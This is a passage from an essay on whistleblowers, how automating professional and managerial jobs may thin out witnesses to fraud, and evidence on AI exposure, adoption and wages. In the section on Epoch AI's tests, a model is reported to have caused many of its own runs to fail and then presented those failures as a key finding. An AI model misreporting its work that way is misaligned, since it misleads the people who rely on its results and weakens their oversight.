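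Professionals and middle managers often have the access and skill to detect wrongdoing because of their jobs. Managers pass instructions down and results up, so they can compare what senior executives asked for with what happened. Lawyers and accountants spend much of their time checking what an organisation does against what the rules allow. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, point out that employees pick up evidence of fraud in their normal work with almost no extra effort, whereas an investor or a securities regulator has to look for it. They add that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If software kept the books and one manager approved them, a company could commit the same fraud with only one person able to recognise it.

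Whistleblowers with expertise may still be ignored or left unprotected. Their expertise can even make speaking up more dangerous, because the people who understand a fraud best have often helped carry it out.

### The accountants at WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, paid other companies to carry many of its calls. In October 2000 these costs were too high for it to make the profits it had led investors to expect. Senior finance staff told two mid-level accountants, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, to hide some of the costs by drawing on money set aside for other bills. Both knew this was wrong and thought about resigning. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, persuaded them to stay, and from the following spring they hid further costs by recording them as investment in equipment.

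In a 2003 Wall Street Journal article, Susan Pulliam described Vinson's position. Vinson earned more than her husband, her job provided the family's health insurance, and she worried about looking for work in middle age. She had the access and skill a whistleblower needs, but poor alternatives if she left her job.

Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, exposed the fraud and tells the story in her memoir *Extraordinary Circumstances* (2008). In May 2002 a colleague passed on a newspaper article about Kim Emigh, a WorldCom budget analyst who had been dismissed after objecting to an instruction to misclassify costs. Cooper's team began examining the company's capital spending. One of her auditors, Gene Morse, searched the accounting system and found entries for hundreds of millions of dollars with nothing to support them. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She went instead to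 the chairman of the board's audit committee and to KPMG, which had just replaced Arthur Andersen as the company's auditor.

The board dismissed Sullivan, and on 25 June 2002 WorldCom announced that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of costs. It went bankrupt within a month. By then Vinson and Normand had been silent for about twenty months. Vinson served five months in prison. A board committee later found that other people in finance had known about the false accounting or suspected it.

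Cooper was in a better position than Vinson to speak up. She had made none of the false entries, her job gave her a reason to ask questions, and she could bypass Sullivan and report to directors who could remove him. KPMG also had no earlier approval of the figures to defend.

### Forty years in Tuskegee

In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began to observe about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors told the men that they had "bad blood" and were getting treatment. Penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, but the doctors kept it from the men.

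The study's doctors published their findings in medical journals from 1936 onwards, so many physicians had both the facts and the training to understand them. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a young doctor in Detroit, read one of the papers and wrote to the researchers to protest. One of them, Anne Yobs, noted that it was the first letter of its kind they had received and that she did not plan to answer it.

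Peter Buxtun, who was not a doctor, interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, where he overheard colleagues talking about the Tuskegee syphilis study. As James Jones recounts in *Bad Blood* (1981), Buxtun complained to his superiors in 1966 and again in 1968. A panel made up almost entirely of doctors met in 1969 and decided that the study should continue. Buxtun, who had left for law school, eventually gave his documents to the Associated Press. Jean Heller's story appeared on 25 July 1972, and the government ended the study that autumn.

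Buxtun's complaints had no effect for nearly six years because he made them to the organisation that ran the study. The case also suggests that experts are not always the best witnesses. The doctors who read the journals apparently saw useful research, and the objection that finally had an effect came from a junior employee without their training. An organisation that automates its junior posts and keeps its experts could therefore lose the people most likely to be shocked.

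### Who detects fraud

The best-known evidence on who exposes corporate wrongdoing comes from Dyck and colleagues. They started with lawsuits that shareholders brought against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, removed those that looked frivolous, and were left with 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

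Employees accounted for 17 per cent of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, came next with 14.5 per cent. The press and industry regulators each had 13 per cent, auditors about 10 and the SEC 7. When the economists gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the press's share rose to almost a quarter.

These figures probably understate what employees contribute, because if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the data would list the journalist as the source. But people other than employees exposed more than four-fifths of the cases. Most of them do not depend on the company for a living, and they could still expose fraud at a company that had automated its finance department. The study also counts only whoever first brought a fraud to light, so it credits the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall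 Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, whom newspapers called the Enron whistleblower.

Employees who exposed fraud usually suffered for it. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing important duties. Some moved to another industry or town. Many others hid their identity, though the paper gives the share as 45 per cent in one place and 37 in another. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

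The evidence so far covers only frauds that were discovered. The same three economists later estimated how many go undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers were eager to find another Enron among them. Suppose that fraud is normally caught at one company in a hundred, but at three in a hundred under this closer scrutiny. If both groups of companies were equally likely to commit fraud, normal scrutiny catches at most a third of it.

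The study's best estimate was that about a third of frauds came to light, with a range from 24 to 45 per cent. This implies that roughly one in ten large American public companies was committing securities fraud in an average year. The estimate relies on alleged fraud, since these cases almost always settle before a verdict, and former Andersen clients may have differed from other companies in ways the comparison missed. Even so, it suggests that insiders were an unreliable safeguard well before AI, because most frauds stayed hidden although several people must usually have known about them.

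### Paying people to speak

Financial rewards seem to make employees more willing to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the United States government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in their sample but only 14 per cent of those in other industries. Healthcare did not have a larger share of frivolous lawsuits, which is some evidence that the rewards had not encouraged false accusations.

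Congress extended the idea to securities fraud in 2010. The SEC now pays informants who voluntarily provide original information between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies whose staff could already claim them under state laws. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent, so rewards may deter some fraud as well as help to expose it.

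The SEC's payments to whistleblowers vary widely from year to year. *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*, an article on an advocacy site, puts them at $600 million for 68 people in the 2023 fiscal year, nearly half of it from a single award of $279 million. They fell to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports that they partly recovered in the year to September 2026, to more than $158 million across 65 awards.

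An informant's chance of getting any of this money is small. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people. It paid 48 people and turned down 275. Excluding the tips from those two people, that is roughly one payment for every 300 tips, though this is only a rough guide to the odds because most of the awards were for tips from earlier years. One informant helped the staff identify witnesses and documents but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money in the case.

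Informants also depend on the SEC's willingness to bring cases. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 fiscal year, 22 per cent fewer than the year before by Law360's calculation in *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. An accountant deciding whether to risk a career would reasonably want to know how often the SEC acts, though the agency says, perhaps rightly, that the number of cases is a poor measure of how well it enforces the law.

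Financial protection against job loss can encourage whistleblowing, as rewards can. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that American workers reported more safety violations to the government after their states raised unemployment benefits. This suggests that AI could discourage whistleblowing even without replacing the workers who witness wrongdoing. If it makes other jobs harder to find, those workers have more to lose by reporting what they see.

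### Legal protection in late 2026

The United States has no general whistleblower law, so protection depends on the industry, the state and the kind of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron and WorldCom, bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud, even if they tell only a supervisor. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the act had led more employees to speak up, although they had only about two years of data. In 2024 the Supreme Court made Sarbanes-Oxley cases easier to win by ruling, in *Murray v. UBS Securities*, that employees need not prove that their employer meant to retaliate. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay, but only to people who have already reported to the SEC.

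Federal employees have their own whistleblower statute, but the people who enforce it have become less independent. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal staff and investigates retaliation against them. The inspectors general were gone as well, so employees had fewer places to report wrongdoing. The statute also no longer protects officials in the Schedule Policy/Career category.

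European Union law is more uniform. A 2019 directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to set up a reporting channel, and it lets workers go straight to a public authority instead. They can go to the press if the public is in imminent danger or if the authority does not act within three months (six in some cases). If a whistleblower suffers at work, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive offers no rewards and covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields. It also leaves in place the rules on classified information and on lawyers' and doctors' confidentiality, so some of the best-informed witnesses must still keep silent.

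Staff at AI companies face a further difficulty, because the dangers that worry them may not be illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise never to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI relented after the press reported this. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected only reports of illegal acts.

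California responded with a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects staff who report that a powerful AI model poses a specific danger of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened other safeguards. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly concerns illegal acts.

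New York's general whistleblower law already covers employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. In September 2026 the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. According to *S. 1792*, a guide to the bill, an AI worker who suffered retaliation for reporting a security flaw or a safety failure could get the job back with double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the National Whistleblower Center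 among 22 groups that support the bill. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that ignores such a risk may therefore be breaking the law, and its staff can lawfully report it.

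Even under a good law, a worker can struggle to prove that she was dismissed for speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues thinking of speaking up may well expect the same uncertainty if they were dismissed.

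### Fewer witnesses

Suppose that everyone who knows about an abuse has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 100 people know, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is about 87 per cent. If only ten know, the chance of a report falls to about 18 per cent. Each of the ten would have to be about nine times as likely to report the abuse to bring it back to 87 per cent.

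The 2 per cent figure is an illustration, and the evidence on undetected fraud suggests it is too high. If about a third of frauds are detected and employees expose about a sixth of those, employees expose about one fraud in twenty. If 100 people typically knew of each fraud, each person would have about a 0.05 per cent chance of reporting it. If only ten people knew, the chance of a report would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, almost exactly in proportion to the number of witnesses.

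People do not decide independently, however, because each witness may hope that somebody else will take the risk. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose each of n witnesses gains v if anyone exposes the wrongdoing, and anyone who speaks loses c. If all of them reason in the same way, each becomes less likely to speak as the group grows, and the chance that nobody speaks is (c/v) raised to the power n/(n − 1). The table compares the two models, with c set at 80 per cent of v.

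| People who know | Chance of a report if each has an independent 2% chance | Chance of a report if each hopes another will speak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 20% |

In Diekmann's model, cutting the number of witnesses from 100 to ten makes a report slightly more likely, because each of the ten feels more responsible. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith tested the model in a laboratory experiment published in 2017. As Diekmann predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were still more likely to produce at least one volunteer. Losing witnesses therefore probably reduces the chance of a report, though by less than the independent model implies. The participants played for small sums, and nobody knows how well the result applies to people who might lose their careers.

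How an employer chooses the remaining staff could matter more than either effect. Suppose ten of the 100 would each speak with a 20 per cent chance and the other 90 never would. The average chance per person is still 2 per cent, and the chance of at least one report is 89 per cent. If the employer keeps ten people at random, the chance of a report falls to about 18 per cent. If it keeps ten of the 90 who would never speak, the chance falls to zero. A small group also makes it harder to stay anonymous, because an employer who knows that only ten people saw a document can question all of them.

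In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a Lawfare article, legal scholars predict that the government will build AI systems that keep its secrets unless the law requires the systems to report wrongdoing. They fear that officials will give these systems the most controversial work because the systems won't expose it. They cite the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison among the scandals that became public only because soldiers or officials spoke up.

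Automation could also make abuses easier to prove, because software can keep a record of every instruction it receives. An investigator would not need a frightened accountant's testimony if the order to hide the costs were still on the system. Morse proved the WorldCom fraud largely from entries stored in the company's own software. But Cooper's team learned where to look from a newspaper article about a dismissed employee, and many SEC informants are valuable because they show investigators where to look.

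The records also have to survive until someone asks for them. American law makes it a crime to destroy documents in order to obstruct a federal investigation, but it does not require companies to create detailed logs or keep them indefinitely. The EU's AI Act requires logs of "high-risk" systems to be kept for at least six months, but that category does not include ordinary bookkeeping. WorldCom's accountants stayed silent for more than 18 months, so even logs kept for the six-month minimum could be deleted before anyone in a similar case spoke up.

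## What estimates of occupational exposure to AI measure

Most attempts to measure how much of professionals' and managers' work AI can do produce occupational exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A high score is not a forecast of job losses, though journalists often treat it as one, and it is an even poorer guide to whether people in the occupation will keep the power to refuse an order.

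### Scoring a compliance lawyer

Researchers usually start from O*NET, a United States government database that lists the tasks of more than 900 occupations. They rate whether a language model could do each task or speed it up, then average the ratings for each occupation.

Most later work builds on *GPTs are GPTs* by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, released as a working paper in March 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. People familiar with OpenAI's models rated the tasks, and so did GPT-4, the company's newest model at the time. On the paper's middle measure, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if the saving would need extra software built around the model, and 0 if neither would save enough.

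The table applies this method to an invented compliance lawyer, whose job is to make sure that a bank obeys the law.

| Task | Score | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise new regulations | 1 | 6 |
| Research legal questions | 1 | 8 |
| Draft the bank's policies | 1 | 6 |
| Write training material | 1 | 4 |
| Answer staff questions about the bank's rules | 0.5 | 5 |
| Compare contracts with the bank's policies | 0.5 | 5 |
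| Search transactions for suspicious patterns | 0.5 | 2 |
| Interview staff about suspected breaches | 0 | 2 |
| Meet the regulator | 0 | 1 |
| Approve or reject new products | 0 | 1 |

The ten scores add up to 5.5, so the lawyer is 55 per cent exposed. The figure is 40 per cent if only the tasks a chatbot could do alone are counted, and 70 per cent if the tasks that need extra software count in full. Weighting the tasks by hours gives 75 per cent, because the lawyer spends most of the week reading and writing. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) instead weights each task by how often people in the occupation do it.

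None of these figures measures how much of the job AI will take over. A lawyer who can draft a policy in half the time still has to draft it. The averages also give little weight to the last task in the table, deciding whether the bank may sell a new product. The lawyer spends only an hour a week on this, but that is when the lawyer can stop the bank from breaking the law. The task makes up a tenth of the simple average and a fortieth of the average weighted by hours.

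Eloundou and her co-authors estimated that chatbots alone could affect more than half of the tasks in 1.8 per cent of jobs. With the extra software they expected developers to build, the figure rose to 46 per cent. Developers have since built much of that software, including agents that search files and use other programs, so the higher figure is now probably the better estimate. But the raters judged the models of early 2023, and most had never done the jobs they rated.

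A fixed list of tasks also misses any work that AI creates. For example, checking the software's summaries might become the compliance lawyer's biggest task, but it isn't in the table. The economic model behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* treats each job as a bundle of tasks and allows for new tasks.

### What people use AI for

Records of what people do with AI are a useful check on the ratings. In 2023 the Pew Research Center expected AI to matter a great deal for operating vehicles and equipment. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found no such work in a large sample of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, though such a sample would not include uses like self-driving lorries. Pew's high rating for creative thinking fitted the sample better, since creative thinking accounted for 15 per cent of the conversations.

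The sample came from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches what people ask Claude to do with the tasks in O*NET. In its March release, Anthropic (2026) reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 per cent of jobs. A task can count even if most people in the job still do it without AI. The data also cover only Claude users, who are more likely than most people to be programmers.

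A score built from these records can measure something quite different from Eloundou's scores. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns define an occupation's exposure as its share of all the conversations. College and university teachers score 20 per cent, partly because O*NET lists 37 kinds of them. Their score means that a fifth of the conversations matched some teaching task, not that AI can do a fifth of a professor's job.

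Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task, with or without asking for corrections afterwards. It counts it as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks Claude to check something or wants to learn. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, augmentation made up 53 per cent of conversations on the Claude.ai website in February 2026, up from 52 per cent three months earlier. Businesses that build Claude into their own software automate more. Anthropic put automation at 77 per cent of their uses in September 2025, but reported a sharp fall the following March.

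The latest release (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, gives no overall split but includes evidence that the split depends heavily on the product. People who wanted a blog post or an article typically went back and forth 13 times with the chat and office versions of Claude, but typically wrote a single prompt in Claude Code, a tool designed for programmers.

The split also describes only the conversation, not what happened to the work afterwards. If a translator asks Claude for a translation and then spends an hour correcting it by hand, Anthropic counts that as automation. It counts a manager working through a plan with Claude as augmentation, even if the manager would otherwise have given the plan to a junior analyst, who has now lost the work.

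### Managers, lawyers, accountants, developers and officials

Which professionals appear most exposed depends on the measure. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal tasks, 35 per cent of those in business and finance, which includes accounting, 32 per cent in management and 29 per cent in computing and mathematics. Computing has the lowest of these four estimates but the largest share of recorded use, with 35 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, compared with 5 per cent for management. In a separate study that March, *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic calculated that Claude already covered 75 per cent of a computer programmer's tasks.

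Lawyers and accountants score highly on most ratings of what AI could do. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, 2023) ranked legal services as the most exposed industry and judges among the twenty most exposed occupations. In the Eloundou paper, GPT-4 rated accountants and auditors 100 per cent exposed on the broadest measure. An auditor with that rating can still be the only person allowed to sign an audit opinion, because the ratings don't measure who has the legal authority to do the work.

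Managers' exposure is harder to measure. They made up 23 per cent of respondents to the survey Anthropic published in June, compared with 7 per cent of American workers, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of Claude sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. Estimates based on tasks might therefore miss much of AI's effect on managers' jobs.

The evidence is thinnest for officials, the people whose refusals restrain the state. They hardly appear as a group because O*NET classifies people by what they do, not by whom they work for. A public prosecutor has the same task list as a lawyer at a bank, and military officers have no task list. Recent tests of AI do not fill the gap. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and software. They left out government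 because they wanted fields where the best models would make the most difference.

Exposure generally rises with pay and education, because language models work with text and better-paid jobs involve more reading, writing and analysis, and less physical work. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that 30 per cent of American workers with at least a bachelor's degree were in highly exposed jobs. Pew's earlier figure was 27 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for people who had not finished high school.

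More experienced workers, however, seem to be less exposed. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years' experience gave a figure roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Respondents most often said AI would never be able to do work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation. Senior staff have an obvious interest in believing this. If they are right, though, AI will replace junior staff well before it replaces the people who usually have the formal power to approve or refuse.

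### From exposure to the loss of a veto

Several different things would have to happen before workers in an occupation with a high exposure score lost their jobs and their influence, and some of those things need not happen. People often overlook this and treat a high score as if it meant that both losses were near.

A bank's compliance lawyer is exposed to AI even before the bank has bought any software. Adoption begins when the lawyer or the bank starts to use AI. The bank has replaced a task when it no longer needs a person for that task, and it has replaced a worker when it no longer employs anyone in the lawyer's post. The lawyer's power to refuse weakens when a refusal harms the bank less than it used to.

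Adoption is well behind exposure. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. An earlier article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, put the overall share at less than a fifth. The Brookings article also notes that several kinds of clerical work rank high on exposure but low on current use, and warns against relying on what companies say about AI, since chief executives would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit they hired too many people.

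Adoption does not always lead to replacement either. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. They also described companies that got the most from AI by reorganising people's roles around it. Anthropic has adopted AI much more extensively than most companies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August its AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company was still hiring, though a smaller share of the new posts were junior technical ones.

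Workers can keep the power to refuse even after their exposed tasks are automated. Suppose the bank automates all seven of the lawyer's exposed tasks but still cannot sell a product without the lawyer's approval. The lawyer has lost most of the old job but kept the veto, which may even be stronger if no colleague is left to approve the product instead. Similarly, judges score highly on exposure because much of their work is reading and writing, but the law still requires a judge to decide the case.

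Now suppose the bank automates only the approvals and leaves the other nine tasks alone, so that software passes any product that meets a checklist. The lawyer works 39 hours instead of 40, for the same pay and title. An economist studying jobs or wages would see no change, but the bank can now sell an unlawful product without any person's approval. The raters' score of zero for this task meant that AI could not save much time on it while doing it equally well, but the bank could automate it anyway, because a bank that wants its products approved may not care how well the software judges them. Utah's prescription trials also automate a veto that takes up very little of a doctor's week.

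Even a lawyer who keeps the power of final approval over products could find it hard to use. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their AI agents produced. A lawyer with that much to read would often have to approve products from summaries that nobody had checked, and would be less likely to notice when to veto one.

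### What AI can do in late 2026

Exposure ratings are informed guesses, so tests on real work are better evidence of what AI can do. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would have, but only one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

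The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which a careless reader could easily have believed.

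In November, Epoch published results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of them met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two of the Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

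This is a hard test. A new employee would get comments on a first draft, and many employers would accept weaker work at a fraction of the price. The test also leaves out some of what AI can already do. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. But the test is small and has no tasks from law, accounting or government.

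The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. Human evaluators compare AI's versions of real freelance projects, such as architectural designs, videos and data analysis, with versions by paid professionals. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. The best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). That is still low, but many of the projects are visual and need skills that a lawyer or an official rarely uses. The July results also predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

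AI does much better when the standard is lower. Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at MIT expected most models to manage 80 to 95 per cent of text-based tasks by 2029, to a standard they called minimally sufficient. They thought widespread automation might be further off in fields that tolerate few errors, which would include much of law and medicine. Forecasts like this go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities AI needs to do AI research are also getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November post from the evaluation group METR.

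The business professor Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, judges it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. His assessment seems about right for the first half of the fourth premise, that AI can replace professionals and managers in their work. AI can now do or greatly speed up most of their reading, writing and analysis, and it is improving quickly. But it cannot yet do most of their jobs from start to finish, to a professional's standard, without someone checking.

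An owner or ruler who wants obedience may not need that much. The tasks that restrain owners and rulers are often short decisions, such as approving a product, renewing a prescription or choosing a tax return to audit. AI can already read the file, reach a decision and write plausible reasons for it. For decisions like these, the main obstacle to replacing people is probably now the law on who must decide, rather than the limits of AI.

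## What has happened to pay, hiring and mobility since 2022

If AI has already made professionals easier to replace, their pay, hiring and job changes should show signs of it. Economists have looked for such signs, mostly in American data, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The clearest changes are among junior staff. The senior staff who usually have the power to approve or refuse seem to have kept their pay, though they are changing employers less often.

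### Pay and moves between jobs

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) comes closest to measuring a change in bargaining power, because it looks at workers' alternatives to their current jobs as well as their pay. It uses two datasets on industries that rely mainly on office work, such as finance, law and software. One is an annual government wage survey covering 431 occupations in these industries up to 2025. The other runs to June 2026 and comes from Revelio, which compiles online CVs, professional profiles and job advertisements.

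ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group of workers to compare against. Azar and colleagues rank occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and her co-authors, and test whether pay in the more exposed occupations fell behind pay in the less exposed ones after 2022. They compare occupations within the same industry and year in the government data, and within the same firm and year in Revelio's data, for example a bank's accountants with its security guards. A bad year for the bank affects both groups, so it cannot easily explain a gap that opens between them.

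The table gives the difference between a highly exposed occupation (at the 90th percentile) and a barely exposed one (at the 10th).

| Outcome | Change in the highly exposed occupation relative to the other |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised wage, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wage, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Share of workers leaving their employer each year | −3.0 percentage points |
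| Share moving to another job within 90 days | −2.8 percentage points |
| Share leaving without a new job in that time | No detectable change |
| Total employment | No detectable change |

These changes are relative, so the accountants' pay may have risen every year, but more slowly than the guards'. Starting and advertised wages probably moved more than the median because employers can lower their offers to new hires much more easily than they can cut existing employees' pay.

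The comparison is also between extremes, while most workers in the government data have fairly similar exposure scores. The same estimate implies a wage gap of only about 2 per cent between an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and one three-quarters of the way up.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the government data, it shrinks to roughly a quarter of its size if Azar and colleagues drop the weights they use to make occupations more comparable. The effect in that data also fell from 6.7 per cent in 2024 to 4.9 per cent in 2025, although AI improved a great deal in that time. In Revelio's data, it grew every year. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because it is the same in both sources and in every variation the researchers tried.

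Job advertisements can also underrepresent small employers. The economists Michael Dalton, Lisa Kahn and Andreas Mueller found that small workplaces advertise fewer of their openings online, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Online job ads can understate small employers' share of hiring opportunities*. Azar and colleagues found that starting wages fell about twice as much in firms with more than 250 employees as in those with fewer than 50, so figures that lean towards large employers may exaggerate the loss across the economy.

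The fall in mobility may matter more than the fall in pay. Before ChatGPT, about ten in every hundred of these workers moved straight to another job each year. In highly exposed occupations, the relative decline since then is almost three per hundred. People in these occupations mostly stayed in their jobs and were no more likely to end up out of work.

### Departures and monopsony power

Workers might be staying put because they are content, or because other employers have stopped making offers. To distinguish between these explanations, Azar and colleagues examined how strongly departures depend on pay. An employer that pays badly normally loses staff to better-paying rivals, which limits how little it can pay. If rivals stop making offers, badly paid staff stay too, so departures should depend less on pay. The employer then has more power to hold pay down, known as monopsony power.

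Economists measure how strongly pay affects departures with an elasticity, the percentage by which departures rise when pay falls by 1 per cent. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it was 5.2 before ChatGPT's release and 2.9 afterwards. At a company that normally loses 160 of every 1,000 such workers a year, a 1 per cent pay cut would have led about eight more to leave before the release and about five more after it.

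A standard formula converts these elasticities into a rough measure of underpayment. If employers use all their power over wages, the value of what a worker produces exceeds the wage by a share of the wage equal to 1 divided by twice the elasticity. For the most exposed fifth, that gap rises from about 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. Azar and colleagues present these figures as an illustration because the formula ignores bargaining, perks and firms' reluctance to pay coworkers differently.

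The elasticity fell at every level of exposure, so part of the change probably reflects the end of the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when almost anyone could find another job. But it fell most for the most exposed workers, so employers gained the most power over them. These workers are still the most willing to leave over pay, but by a smaller margin than before.

Firms may want less of the work that AI can do, they may have become choosier, or workers may be struggling to move into other fields. Azar and colleagues cannot separate these causes. Each one worsens workers' outside options, which is enough to lower pay in the wage formula even if nothing else has made employers more powerful.

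The threat of AI might have the same effect before employers adopt it, as Arnoud found with earlier kinds of automation. In Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, Phil Camporeale, an investment strategist at JPMorgan, describes workers in exposed industries as "more desperate in a way to keep their jobs" and less inclined to demand the wages they once did. This is one strategist's impression, but exposure scores would not separate the effects of such fear from those of actual replacement.

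### Why senior staff show no clear loss

By 2026 the relative fall in starting wages was about 7.5 per cent for junior positions, 3.2 per cent for mid-level ones and 1.8 per cent for senior ones. The senior estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but this does not show that senior positions had no loss, because Azar and colleagues' average estimates for the whole period since 2022 are fairly close for senior and mid-level positions (1.8 and 2.5 per cent).

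Rank matters more than age. Junior staff over 40 had the largest estimated loss of any group, so the losses are not limited to new graduates. An experienced bookkeeper who never became a manager may be worse off than a young manager.

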